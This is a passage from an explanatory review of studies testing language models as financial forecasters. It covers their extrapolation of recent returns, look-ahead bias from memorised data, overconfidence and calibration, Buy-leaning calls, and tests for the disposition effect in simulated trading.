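GPT-4o responded more strongly to recent gains than to recent losses, while people did the opposite. A ten-point gain in the latest week raised a stock 4.1 places in GPT-4o's ranking, and a ten-point loss lowered it 3.6 places. In people's rankings, the same gain raised a stock 1.0 place and the same loss lowered it 1.7. GPT-4o's half-place gap is only about two standard errors, which is weak evidence by itself, but the gap grew to 1.3 places with 24 weeks of returns. GPT-4o behaved more like people for older weeks, when losses from two or more months back still lowered a stock's rank but gains of the same age no longer raised it.

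### New labels, charts and the last column

Chen and colleagues then gave the model the same numbers, falsely labeled as quarterly changes in each company's cash flow. Ten extra points in the latest period had the same effect as before, 3.9 places. Adding each company's trading data and accounts to the prompt reduced the effect only slightly, to between 3.6 and 3.7 places.

GPT-4o showed the same habit after Chen and colleagues replaced "returns" with "cash flow", which suggests that it did not learn the habit specifically from the way people talk about share prices. They conclude that the model extrapolates from financial data in general. But simply sorting by the last column would produce the same result, so a position effect remains possible here too.

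Charts partly avoid this problem because they have no last printed number. When GPT-4o worked from charts, it still gave the latest week the most weight, but a return ten points higher in that week raised a stock's ranking by only 0.6 places, and the weights faded gradually over the earlier weeks. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that the extrapolation extends to images. The direction of the effect supports them, but the twelve weekly returns explained only 2.4% of the variation in the chart-based rankings, against 35% with numbers, so these rankings depended almost entirely on something else, perhaps misreadings. The latest week is also at the right-hand edge of a chart, so the model may have favoured it because of its position.

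### Forecasts in percentages

Measuring how strongly a model extrapolates requires forecasts in percentages, because a ranking doesn't show how large the expected differences are. A forecaster who expects last week's winner to beat the other stocks by five percentage points will give the same ranking as one who expects a gap of a hundredth of a point.

Gao and colleagues collected return forecasts from Qwen3-32B. For every company in the S&P 500 and every month from January 2016 to December 2024, they gave the model the past twelve monthly returns, with no name or date, and asked for the next month's return. This produced 51,724 forecasts. The weight on the latest month was 0.394, so a stock that had risen 10% that month got a forecast about 3.9 points higher than a stock that had not moved. The corresponding weight for actual returns was −0.048, so a 10% rise was followed, on average, by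 a return about half a point lower.

The model's forecasts put a weight of 0.111 on the month before the latest, and between 0.018 and 0.038 on the older months for which Gao and colleagues report a figure. Momentum could in principle justify some of the weight on these earlier months, but nothing justifies the weight on the latest month. In this sample, the actual weights on the earlier months were all slightly negative, and none was distinguishable from zero.

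Qwen's forecasts also varied too much. Their standard deviation was 4.5 percentage points. Actual returns had a standard deviation of 8.9 points, but past returns explained only 0.7% of their variation, so a good forecast based on past returns alone should have had a standard deviation of less than one point. Most of the variation in Qwen's forecasts was therefore error.

Gao and colleagues also report that higher forecasts were followed by lower returns. A stock with a forecast ten points higher returned about 0.7 points less in the following month. This result is fragile. They compared each stock with its own average over the whole nine years, including months that were still to come, which by itself biases the estimates slightly downward. If a stock's next return is unrelated to its latest one, nine years of monthly data give a bias of about −0.01 in the weight on the latest return, a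 fifth of the −0.048 they found. They report results without this comparison only for two reworded versions of the prompt. In both, the negative relation shrank by more than half and was no longer significant.

### Forecasts of the whole market

Testers can compare a model's forecasts for a single index with a long-running survey. Every week the American Association of Individual Investors asks its members whether the market will rise, stay the same or fall over the next six months, the same question Chen and colleagues used in their simulations. Chen and colleagues also asked GPT-4o this question for each of 438 months from July 1987 to June 2024, this time giving it the S&P 500's actual returns over the previous twelve months. They scored its answers as before, and scored the survey as the share of optimists minus the share of pessimists.

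GPT-4o's weight on the latest month was 9.17, against 1.42 for the investors. These weights are not directly comparable, because an average of many people's survey answers varies less than one respondent's answers, which can only be 1, 0 or −1. Dividing each weight by the standard deviation of its own series (0.72 for GPT-4o and 0.18 for the survey) gives 12.7 and 7.9, so GPT-4o reacted about 1.6 times as strongly. GPT-4o also put reliably positive weight on all twelve months, while the investors' weights fell to zero after about four.

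Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave similar results, with weights on the latest month of 10.6 and 12.0. Their answers correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.74 and 0.67. Gemini 2.5 Pro's weights were the most concentrated on the latest few months. Warnings in the prompt weakened GPT-4o's extrapolation but did not remove it.

None of the past twelve monthly returns reliably predicted the market's return over the following six months. But the index rose by 0.73% a month on average, so the best forecast in nearly every month was "up". If monthly returns were independent and roughly normal, that forecast would have been right about two-thirds of the time. GPT-4o's median answer was "no change". Its forecasts for single stocks were too high on average, so general pessimism does not explain this.

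Chen and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to explain each of the 438 forecasts. The most common reason was that recent returns had been positive and pointed to upward momentum. This fits the regression weights, but a model can write a plausible reason for an answer it reached some other way, so the explanations add little to the regression.

Bybee's earlier paper *The Ghost in the Machine* (2023) pointed in the same direction. It used a language model to generate economic expectations from historical newspaper articles, and found human-like extrapolation over longer horizons than the one-week contests. According to Markus' Academy's *ChatGPT's Stock Return Biases*, which summarises a January 2026 talk by Clifton Green, one of Chen's co-authors, Green described the finding this way: when the news is good today, the model predicts good news tomorrow. However, newspaper articles are full of names,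 dates and events, and a model trained on text from later years may already have been trained on what happened next.

### Look-ahead bias

Tests on historical returns go wrong mainly when the model saw the outcomes in its training data, which inflates its forecasting results. Economists call this look-ahead bias.

In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) tested how well GPT-4o recalls economic data by giving it only the name of a series and a date. For dates from 1990 to September 2023, before the end of the model's training data, its average error was 0.03 percentage points for the US unemployment rate and 0.15 points for GDP growth. For later dates, the errors rose to 0.26 and 0.95 points. The model also gave the exact closing level of the S&P 500 for some dates.

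Telling the model to ignore data it had seen in training did not work. Lopez-Lira and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to use no information from after 2010 and asked whether growth in a given quarter would exceed 2.5%. It was right 97.6% of the time for quarters before 2010, 98.0% for quarters after 2010, and 40% for quarters after its training data ended.

Masking, or removing details that identify a company or date, is a better idea but can also fail. The same researchers stripped names, places, dates and figures from the opening statements of companies' earnings calls. One masked statement still mentioned production delays, a large order, changes in tax law and a network of design centres. GPT-4o correctly named the company (the furniture maker Ethan Allen), the quarter and the year. It also recognised Apple, Meta and Microsoft from all of their masked calls.

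Lopez-Lira and colleagues conclude that a model's forecast for a year covered by its training data, such as 2015, does not show whether the model reasoned or remembered. An accurate forecast may come from good reasoning or from recalling the outcome, and a poor one may come from bad reasoning or from recalling and imitating what forecasters predicted at the time. Instructions in the prompt cannot separate these cases because they do not change the model's parameters. Failing to elicit a memory does not prove that the model has none, since a different prompt might succeed.

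The possibility that a model recalls actual returns is a stronger objection to tests of skill than to tests of extrapolation. Gao and colleagues defend their results by arguing that if GPT-4o or Qwen3-32B had recalled the returns, their forecasts should have moved towards them. Recall would then make the bias look smaller than it is. A model could still imitate the mood of a year such as 2016, but this is unlikely if nothing in the prompt reveals that the numbers come from that year.

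Using anonymous returns makes it harder for a model to recall the outcome instead of forecasting it. An earnings call contains dozens of clues, while twelve weekly returns of an unnamed stock contain very few and probably appear in that form almost nowhere in the training text. Index returns are easier to identify. The S&P 500 has lost more than a fifth of its value in only one month since the Second World War, October 1987, so any postwar list of monthly returns that includes such a loss can be dated. The market test by Chen and colleagues is therefore more vulnerable to memorisation than their contests. Their simulated market histories reduce this concern, because GPT-4o extrapolated there too and cannot have memorised returns that never happened.

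A tester can also run a quick check by giving the model the same numbers and asking which stock or index they belong to, and in what year. Repeated right answers show that the anonymising has failed, but wrong answers are only weak evidence that it worked.

### Checks for forecasts with names and dates

In many real uses, people cannot hide the company or the date from the model. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025) propose a statistical check for these cases in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*. They tried it on Llama-3.3-70B, a Meta model with training data up to December 2023. They give the model a company's name, its ticker and a date, and ask whether the share price went up or down that day, with "unknown" also allowed. They then combine the probabilities the model assigns to "up" and "down" into a score L, between 0 and 1, which measures how strongly the model commits to an outcome when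 it has only its training to go on.

Kodak is their clearest example. On 28 July 2020 the company announced a $765 million government loan to make drug ingredients, and the next day its shares rose by as much as 318%. Llama put a probability of about 0.9999 on "up" when given only the company's name, its ticker and the date of the rise. If a historical test showed the model the Kodak headline and counted its answer as a good forecast, the model would be getting credit for remembering the rise.

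The check itself is a regression:

$$r_{i,t+1} = \varphi\,S_{i,t} + \eta\,L_{i,t+1} + \delta\,(S_{i,t} \times L_{i,t+1}) + \text{controls} + \text{noise}$$

S is the model's reading of a news headline, scored 1 for good, 0 for neutral and −1 for bad. If the forecasts rely partly on memory, S should predict returns better on days when L is high, so δ should be positive. Across 91,357 headlines from 2012 to 2023, each one-step increase in S was associated with a next-day return 0.14 percentage points higher when L was 0, and 0.30 points higher when L was 1. About half of the apparent skill on the best-remembered days therefore seems to come from memory.

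In 2024, after the end of Llama's training data, L fell almost to zero for every company and day, and δ was no longer significant. Gao and colleagues treat both facts as confirmation. The fall in L is convincing, but the change in δ is much less so, because a regression can hardly detect the effect of a variable that barely varies. Each step in the headline readings still predicted 0.44 points of return in 2024, so memory inflated the earlier results but did not create all of the skill.

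In *Fake Date Tests*, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) of the Bank of Russia describe a check that needs no access to a model's probabilities. They ask for the same forecast twice and change only the date. One prompt tells the model that today is 15 May 2005, gives the current interest rate, growth and inflation in the United States, asks for the central bank's rate a year later, and forbids any knowledge from after May 2002. A second prompt has the same figures and ban but sets the date well after the model's release. A model that obeyed the ban would give the same range of answers to both. A difference suggests that knowledge of what happened after 2005 is leaking into the first forecast.

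Another version of the test bans only information from after the forecast date, so the model may use everything up to May 2005. A difference between the results for 2005 and for the imaginary future date can then also come from context, because the model has read about the world of 2005 in far more detail. This affects real use, because an agent working two years after its training ended lacks the background knowledge that helped it in historical tests. Kimi-K2, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1 failed both versions.

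It is hard to tell from a single reply whether a model is forecasting or remembering. In one reply, the model cited only the 1990s and said the central bank would probably raise its rate by a quarter point at each of its next eight meetings, or about two points in all. The central bank then did exactly that. The reasoning is sensible and the forecast could be genuine, but the model could equally well have remembered the outcome from its training data and added an argument for it.

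A tester can adapt the fake-date test to stock returns by sending the same list of returns in separate prompts, with a date from 2019, with a date from 2029 and with no date. If the forecasts differ by more than they do across repeated runs of the same prompt, the model is responding to the date. A model can pass this test and still have look-ahead bias, as Eliseev and Seleznev point out about their own test.

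### Data from after the training cutoff

A test can completely rule out recall only if it uses returns from after the model's training period. Chen and colleagues ran such a test on GPT-4o with simulated contests, each among ten real stocks drawn at random from one industry. An extra ten percentage points of return in the latest week raised a stock's forecast rank by 2.3 places in contests from 2023, inside the training period, and by 2.6 places in contests from 2024, after it, so extrapolation was no weaker when the model could not have seen the outcome.

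Lopez-Lira and colleagues warn against using a small sample of later data as a side check on a large historical test, because one cannot use a small sample to distinguish skill from memory. They recommend making the later data the main test or not relying on the comparison at all. Their advice is right for measuring accuracy. If a forecast has a correlation of 0.03 with returns, it takes about 4,400 independent observations for that correlation to be two standard errors from zero, and stocks that rise and fall together provide far fewer independent observations than their number suggests.

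Extrapolation weights are much easier to measure than forecasting skill, because they depend only on the prompt and the forecast, not on the noisy returns that follow. In the 2024 contests, eight months of data were enough to estimate GPT-4o's weight on the latest week with a standard error of about 4% of its value. A firm can therefore learn within weeks of a new model's release whether it extrapolates, but may need years to learn whether its forecasts make money.

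The date that matters in these tests is the model's release, not the cutoff its developer announces. Eliseev and Seleznev avoid the word "cutoff" because models often know about events after that date. Sources can also disagree about the cutoff. For GPT-4o, Lopez-Lira and colleagues give October 2023, while Chen and colleagues give December 2023. Access to a search engine can also expose a model to later information, since a search run today for news about a past month may return pages from after that month.

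The benchmark doesn't need this precaution, because the regression of returns on past returns involves no language model. A tester can estimate the b's from decades of history and compare them with β's from the few months since the release. A long history is also better for estimating the b's. In the two years of the contests, the latest week's return showed no reversal at all, so a tester who used only those years would have seen nothing wrong with forecasts that put a small positive weight on it.

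## Testing whether a model is overconfident or too optimistic

A model can weigh past returns sensibly and still make forecasts that are too high or too precise. People may call a model overconfident for any of three reasons. Its ranges may be too narrow, so that outcomes fall outside them too often. Its probabilities may be too extreme, so that events it gives a 90% probability happen only 70% of the time. Or its forecasts may be too high, which is optimism and is unrelated to precision. A model can have any of these faults without the others, so a tester has to measure each one separately.

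### Measuring each fault

To test ranges, the tester asks the model for a low figure that the outcome has a 10% chance of falling below and a high figure that the outcome has a 10% chance of exceeding. The two figures make an 80% range. Coverage is the share of outcomes that land inside such ranges.

Suppose a model gives 80% ranges for 20 stocks, and 13 of the returns (65%) land inside. The model may be overconfident, but a forecaster whose ranges were exactly right would do that badly about 9% of the time. With 500 ranges and the same coverage, the standard error is 1.8 percentage points, so the shortfall is more than eight standard errors, too large to plausibly be luck. The 500 ranges should come from many different months, because stocks rise and fall together.

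The tester should also count how many outcomes fall above the range and how many fall below it. With an exact 80% range, 10% fall above and 10% fall below. If the range is centred correctly but too narrow, too many outcomes fall outside it on both sides, whereas if it has the right width but sits too high, most of the misses fall below it.

Coverage is easy to game. A forecaster who gives an absurdly wide range four times out of five, and an absurdly narrow one the fifth time, gets 80% coverage and is useless. Qin and Andriushchenko (2026), in *QuantSightBench*, therefore also use an interval score, which adds a penalty for misses to the width of the range:

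$$S = (u - l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(l - y,\,0) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(y - u,\,0)$$

Here l and u are the ends of the range, y is the outcome, and α is the allowed chance of a miss, which is 0.2 for an 80% range. A range from −8% to 12% scores 20, its width, if the return lands inside. If the return is 15%, the score is 20 + 10 × 3, or 50. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster gets the best score on average by reporting its actual percentile estimates.

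The usual measure for probabilities is the Brier score, the average of (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. If an event has a true chance of 60%, a forecast of 60% scores 0.24 on average and a forecast of 90% scores 0.33. The difference of 0.09 is the square of the 0.3 by which the second forecast was too high.

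A tester can check whether probabilities are too extreme by grouping forecasts by stated probability and counting how often the events in each group happened. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) used this method on forecasts of a model's chances of settling 87 open conjectures in geometry.

| Stated probability | Conjectures | Average stated | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
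| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 (4.8%) |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 (5.3%) |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 (17.6%) |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 (37.5%) |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0 |

The model's average probability was 61.7%, but it solved 10.3% of the conjectures. Its Brier score was 0.351, which is worse than saying 50% every time. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) uses a 1973 formula to split the Brier scores of event forecasts into reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty. For the figures in the table, that is about 0.267 − 0.010 + 0.093. Uncertainty is the score for saying 10.3% about every conjecture. Resolution is the credit for telling likely successes from unlikely ones, and reliability is the penalty for gaps between stated and observed rates. The model scored worse than it would have by saying 10.3% every time, almost entirely because of this penalty. Its ranking of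 the conjectures still had some value, since it solved 6 of the 26 it rated at 70% or more and only 3 of the other 61.

Optimism is the simplest fault to define. It is the average forecast minus the average outcome, which is harder to measure in markets because outcomes there are noisy.

### GPT-4o's forecasts of monthly returns

Chen and colleagues tested GPT-4o both for optimism and for forecast ranges that were too narrow. They drew 500 random pairs of a stock and a month from 1926 to 2023, gave the model the stock's previous 120 monthly returns, and asked for the next month's expected return and the 10th and 90th percentiles of that month's return. They got 485 usable answers.

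The average forecast was 2.0% a month, or about 27% a year compounded. The returns in the prompts averaged 1.38% a month (about 18% a year), and the returns that followed averaged 1.12% (about 14% a year). The gap between forecasts and historical averages is statistically significant, but the gap between forecasts and later returns is not (p = 0.11). That p-value implies a standard error of about 0.55 percentage points, so 485 outcomes are too few to establish a difference of 0.9 points. In an earlier run with 10,000 prompts, that difference was highly significant. A tester with a small budget should therefore compare forecasts with the historical average, even though that average is probably a little too high because it includes only companies that survived ten years.

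GPT-4o almost never forecast a negative return (0.62% of answers), which Chen and colleagues count as part of the bias. This seems to be their weakest evidence, since investors would rarely hold a risky stock they expected to lose money, and a ten-year average return can be negative through bad luck alone. The better evidence is that the median and upper percentiles of the forecasts were also too high. When asked instead for the average monthly return over the next ten years, the model answered 4.11%, which would turn $1 into about $125 over that period.

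GPT-4o's 80% ranges contained the next month's return 69.3% of the time. Ranges from the 10th to the 90th percentile of the 120 returns in the prompt would have contained it 78.0% of the time. The model's ranges averaged 21.1 percentage points wide, compared with 24.8 for the historical ranges.

More returns came in above GPT-4o's range (19.3%) than below it (11.4%), the reverse of what optimism alone would produce. Single stocks occasionally have enormous monthly gains, so their returns have a long upper tail. GPT-4o set its high figure too low to allow for this tail, even though it also set its expected return too high. When Chen and colleagues varied the requested confidence from 60% to 98%, the ranges widened as they should but stayed narrower than the historical ones, especially at the highest confidence levels.

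People do worse than GPT-4o. If returns were normal and the ranges well centred, the executives' 36% coverage, described earlier, would mean their ranges were nearly two-thirds too narrow, compared with about a fifth for GPT-4o. The comparison favours GPT-4o because it saw ten years of the stock's own returns. Chen and colleagues also cite an experiment by Hartzmark and Sussman in which people did see past returns. These participants did better than the executives, but their ranges hardly widened when the experimenters asked for more confidence. Asking them to spread probabilities over bands of possible returns reduced their optimism, but the same question did not reduce GPT-4o's.

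The optimism also depends on how the tester shows the data. GPT-4o's forecasts were above the historical average when it saw plain numbers or bar charts of returns, but significantly below it when it saw line charts of prices. The 1.76-point difference between the two charts, reported earlier, is nearly three times the 0.62-point gap that Chen and colleagues found with plain numbers. People, by contrast, forecast lower returns from return bars than from price lines. They also forecast higher returns when asked for a percentage than when asked for a price, while GPT-4o gave about the same answer to both questions.

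### Ranges from newer models

Qin and Andriushchenko tested 11 models newer than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, on 1,000 numerical questions, such as the size of the silver market's supply deficit in 2025. The models could search about 320,000 news articles published up to August 2025, and the questions came from articles dated September 2025 to January 2026. The models were asked for intervals that would contain the true answer 90% of the time, but none reached that coverage. Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest with 79.1%, followed by Grok 4 with 76.4% and GPT-5.4 with 75.3%, while DeepSeek v3.2 reached 61.5%. Newer versions generally did better than older ones from the same company, so overconfidence seems to be shrinking. Coverage was above 80% for most models when the answer was between 1 and 10, and below 65% for most when it exceeded 100,000.

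The figures for genuine forecasts may be lower. One sample question asks how much climate finance rich countries agreed to provide by 2035. Governments settled that in November 2024, so a model could have known the answer.

Models' ranges fall further short at higher confidence levels. In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) asked several models for 99% ranges on questions that called for rough estimates. The ranges contained the answer 65% of the time on average, so they missed about 35 times as often as they should have. Epstein and colleagues suggest that the models behave as if they drew their answers from the middle of a distribution and ignored its tails. GPT-4o's results on stocks partly fit this explanation. Its shortfall was also largest at the widest ranges, but it cut off only the upper tail.

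### Probabilities for real events

Li and colleagues took 3,000 resolved yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events and the price serves as a probability. They gave six models only the question, with no search. On questions resolved after mid-2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.6 had Brier scores between 0.183 and 0.192, where lower is better. Predicting the overall rate of "yes" for every question would have scored 0.216. Opus 4.6 did slightly worse than Opus 4.1.

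Systems that search the news and combine several forecasts do much better. The forecasting site Metaculus compares the ten best bots in each of its tournaments with professional forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the bots' score relative to the professionals was −20.0 in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in summer 2026. The last gap is statistically indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.935). The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) reports a similar result on another benchmark, although its human forecasts date from 2024. Those forecasts came from people with outstanding records in such contests. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) puts general models such as ChatGPT and Claude about six months behind these specialised systems.

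Since these scores punish extreme probabilities that turn out wrong, the best systems of 2026 can't be badly overconfident about events. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, reports, however, that ordinary frontier models' probabilities on prediction markets exceed the observed frequencies, and that versions that reason at length are worse calibrated because deliberation raises their confidence without adding evidence. But Qin and Andriushchenko found that more reasoning usually improved coverage (from 65% to 73% for Claude Opus 4.5), so the effect may depend on the kind of question.

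*Do Your Own Research* (2026) measured expected calibration error, the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, on 265 questions. A small open model trained to forecast had the lowest error, 0.128, ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini models. However, with 265 questions split into ten equal groups, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would typically score about 0.06 by chance. Models with similar accuracy can also differ in calibration. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) found that four frontier agents made much the same predictions for 104 matches but differed sharply in calibration, and none beat the betting market.

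### Whether calibration carries over to markets

Matching good human forecasters is easier than beating a market price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, analysed 527 entries to ForecastBench, many of which had the market price for each question in their prompts. Of these, 442 scored significantly worse than the market price, and none was demonstrably better once Dominus corrected for the number of tests. The benchmark's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Always answering 50% would have scored 50, and copying the price would have scored 70.9. GPT-4o's ranges also did worse than the information in its prompt allowed, since the prompt contained the returns that would have given 78% coverage.

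Other evidence on financial questions is mixed. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) found that 11 of 12 models scored worse on economics and finance than on politics. On Li and colleagues' crypto questions, the Claude models scored slightly better than they did overall, though possibly only because more of those questions had lopsided outcomes. In *Calibration-Induced Degeneracy in LLM Financial Forecasting* (2026), a language model scored the next day's market risk on 856 days. A calibration rule fitted to 2022 data gave those scores a weight of zero. Letting the weight take either sign did not reliably improve the forecasts, but a plain count of headlines did improve them.

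A good record of forecasting events such as elections is weak evidence that a model is well calibrated on returns. The justified probability for the direction of a share price is nearly always a little above 50%, so a model that gives 80% is almost certainly overconfident. A model that always gave the base rate would be well calibrated but of no use for choosing between stocks. Testers should therefore report calibration separately from resolution, which measures how well forecasts distinguish more likely outcomes from less likely ones.

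### A live record of Buy calls

*Unanimously Bullish* (Zhang, 2026) recorded daily Buy and Sell calls from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 large US-listed stocks, mostly technology companies, from 17 February to 24 November 2026. Sell made up 1.8% of Claude's 1,109 calls, 8.5% of Gemini's 685 and 27.5% of DeepSeek's 746. Zhang also made 833 calls by hand, of which 3 were Sell, so the human was the most bullish of the four.

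A model can reasonably lean towards Buy, because stocks rise more often than they fall. In calm markets, 53.2% of the stocks in the ledger were higher 20 trading days later, but Claude's calls, nearly all Buys, were right 48.1% of the time and Gemini's 49.7%. After the market had fallen, 61.9% of stocks rose over the next 20 days, and Claude was right 62.8% of the time and Gemini 64.0%. Both models' accuracy rose and fell with the market, as it would if they always said Buy.

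On 189 occasions all three models made a call on the same stock on the same day. All three said Buy in 97.0% of these cases in calm markets and 95.6% after a fall. The average correlation between their errors, ρ, was 0.96, and Zhang converts this into an effective number of independent voters:

$$n = \frac{3}{1 + 2\rho} = \frac{3}{1 + 1.92} \approx 1.03$$

The majority vote of the three models was right 59.9% of the time. Three independent voters with the same individual accuracy would have been right 64.9% of the time, so consulting all three models is roughly like consulting one.

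The correlation is less informative than it looks. Two models that both say Buy are right or wrong together whatever their reasons, so models that share a lean toward Buy will almost automatically have a correlation near 1. Zhang also drops a stock and day from the comparison if any model answers Hold, so the true agreement is probably lower. Still, Li and colleagues found something similar with probabilities, which leave models more room to differ. Their models' errors on individual events had a correlation of 0.62 after mid-2025, and by Zhang's formula three of them would count as about 1.3 independent models. Some of that correlation is unavoidable, because every good forecaster will miss a real surprise.

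Zhang's record is a single ledger from one author, who chose the stocks and added to the list along the way. Its 194 trading days contain fewer than ten non-overlapping 20-day periods, so the accuracy figures rest on far less evidence than a reader would expect from the number of calls. The record also covers only one market fall, in October and November, when the Nasdaq-100 index lost 19.7% and Nvidia 47.1%. DeepSeek's share of Buys dropped in those months and Claude's stayed high, but one fall isn't enough to tell whether that difference would recur.

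A firm can test its own model for a lean towards Buy without waiting for the market to fall. It can reverse the sign of every return in a set of return histories and ask the model for a call on both the original and reversed versions. A model without the lean would choose Sell on the reversed histories about as often as it chooses Buy on the originals, apart from a slight excess of Buys justified by the stock market's usual upward drift.

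## Testing how a model sells, holds and takes risks

An agent that runs a portfolio has to decide when to sell as well as what to buy. Apart from its effect on tax, the price the agent paid for a share should not affect the decision to sell. A tester can look for a disposition effect in the trading record without asking the agent for forecasts.

### Odean's measure

Counting the winners and losers that an agent sold is not enough, because in a rising market most of its positions are winners and most of its sales will be too. Odean compared sales with opportunities to sell. On each day when an account sells something, the tester sorts its positions into gains it realised by selling, gains it kept ("paper" gains), realised losses and paper losses. Then

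$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{realised gains}}{\text{realised gains} + \text{paper gains}}, \qquad \text{PLR} = \frac{\text{realised losses}}{\text{realised losses} + \text{paper losses}}$$

PGR is the share of gains realised and PLR is the share of losses realised. *Corporate transparency and the disposition effect* (2026) calls PGR − PLR the classic measure, and a positive value indicates a disposition effect.

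Suppose that on the days when an agent sells, it holds 400 positions at a gain and 100 at a loss, and it sells 60 of the winners and 10 of the losers. PGR is 15% and PLR is 10%, a difference of five percentage points. That is about the same as the difference among Odean's investors, who realised 14.8% of their gains and 9.8% of their losses. If the agent had sold 20 of the losers instead, PLR would be 20% and the difference would be minus five points, even though the agent would still have sold three times as many winners as losers.

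The five-point difference in this example has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so it could easily be due to chance. Most of the uncertainty comes from having only 100 losing positions. With 400, the standard error would fall to 2.3 points. A tester who controls the prices should therefore simulate them so that about half the positions lose value. The true uncertainty is larger than these standard errors, because an agent's decisions within one run depend on each other.

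The difference between PGR and PLR also shrinks as the portfolio grows, because an agent that sells one position realises 20% of a five-position portfolio but only 2% of a fifty-position one. The ratio PGR/PLR, which was 1.5 for Odean's investors, is less affected by portfolio size. *Corporate transparency and the disposition effect* reports a 2024 finding that people show a large disposition effect when their portfolio as a whole is at a loss and a much weaker one when it is at a gain, so the test should include both cases.

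### Two positions and one sale

In a trading record, the effect of the purchase price is hard to separate from news, price trends and other reasons to sell. A more direct test gives the model two positions with the same expected return, one above its purchase price and one below, and asks which to sell. Neither answer is wrong, so a single reply doesn't show a bias. The tester has to collect many replies, then swap the two purchase prices, keep the rest of the prompt the same and ask again.

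Suppose the model sells asset A in 80% of replies when A is the winner and in 30% when A is the loser. Some of that may be a tendency to pick A, perhaps because the prompt lists it first. But averaged over both versions, the model sells the winner 75% of the time, and only the purchase prices can explain that. The prompt should also state that the account is tax-free.

Yee and Koh (2026), in *Large Language Models as Calibrated Measurement Instruments for Behavioral Parameters*, gave GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Haiku portfolio choices with invented assets. They measured the proportion of gains realized divided by the proportion of losses realized (PGR/PLR), taking 1.0 as no bias and 1.60 as the human figure. The models scored 0.06, 0.06, 0.12 and 0.00, respectively. They describe these results as near-zero disposition effects and as a sign that models are more rational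 than people.

Yee and Koh define their measure as the ratio of the proportion of gains realised (PGR) to the proportion of losses realised (PLR). If a model must sell either one winner or one loser, a ratio of 1.60 means that it sells the winner 62% of the time. A ratio of 0.06 means that it does so 6% of the time, which would be a strong bias towards selling losers. "Near zero" would be the right description only if the figures were differences between PGR and PLR, in which case 0.06 would mean selling the winner 53% of the time. The raw counts would show which reading is correct, and testers should always report them. Yee and Koh call the measure unreliable because it varied widely between models and between halves of their data.

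Their baseline prompt also casts the model as an analytical investor who decides by expected value, so the scores measure how the models behaved after being told to be rational. An agent with an ordinary prompt might do worse.

Yee and Koh also wrote scenarios in which one sale is clearly right. In one scenario, asset K427 has fallen from $100 to $85 and X198 has risen from $100 to $115. Both have the same expected return, but the investor can deduct 10% of a loss from income taxed at 30%, so selling the loser saves $15 × 0.10 × 0.30, or $0.45 a share. In another, the winner has just missed its earnings forecast by 40% and lost a major contract. In a third, shares have risen above their target weight in the portfolio. Pass rates on the scenarios for this bias ranged from 65% (Claude 3.5 Haiku) to 88% (GPT-4o mini).

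These pass rates are weak evidence that the models lack a disposition effect, because in two of the three cases an investor with the bias would make the right sale anyway.

| Scenario | Right sale | Sale the disposition effect predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Equal prospects, tax relief on losses | Loser | Winner |
| Bad news about the winner | Winner | Winner |
| Shares above their target weight after a rise | Winners | Winners |
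| Bad news about the loser | Loser | Winner |

Yee and Koh also require the model to give the right reason, but a model can write a good reason for a sale it would have made anyway. A tester should add the case in the last row, because only that case and the tax case distinguish good judgement from the bias.

A model may use reference points other than the purchase price when it decides whether to sell a share. *Agent-Based Simulation of a Financial Market with Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes the purchase price from the share's all-time high and low. For example, two shares can both be up 20% on their purchase price while one is at its all-time high and the other has fallen from a higher price. The paper conjectures that models sell a winning share early when it is near its all-time high and tolerate more risk once it has dropped below that high. A tester can check this by keeping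 the purchase price and current price fixed and changing only the price path between them.

### Selling in a simulated market

In *Dissecting AI Trading*, Ouyang and Sui (2026) looked for the disposition effect in agents that traded with each other. They used fourteen models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Grok 3 and Llama 4 Maverick. Each agent began with 100 units of cash and 4 shares and traded for 20 periods. Cash earned 5% a period. Each share paid a dividend of 0.4 or 1.0 with equal probability, which averages 0.7, and at the end the experimenters bought back every share for 14. The fundamental value was therefore 0.7/0.05 = 14 in every period, and the agents' prompt included this information.

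Ouyang and Sui counted an agent as a seller in any period when its sell orders exceeded its buy orders, and as holding a gain when the last price was above the average price it had paid. Across 65,303 observations, agents with a gain were 5.0 percentage points more likely to be sellers, or 3.9 points after controlling for differences between rounds and between simulations. Controlling for the agents' price forecasts as well cut these estimates to 1.6 and 3.3 points, both still statistically significant. Ouyang and Sui conclude that the purchase price affects sales independently of what the agents expect.

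A serious objection is that the effect Ouyang and Sui measured may be partly good judgement. The agents did not buy their first four shares, so Ouyang and Sui assigned those shares a purchase price of 14, the known fundamental value. An agent that never bought any more therefore had a "gain" exactly when the price was above 14, which is when the shares were overpriced and selling was sensible.

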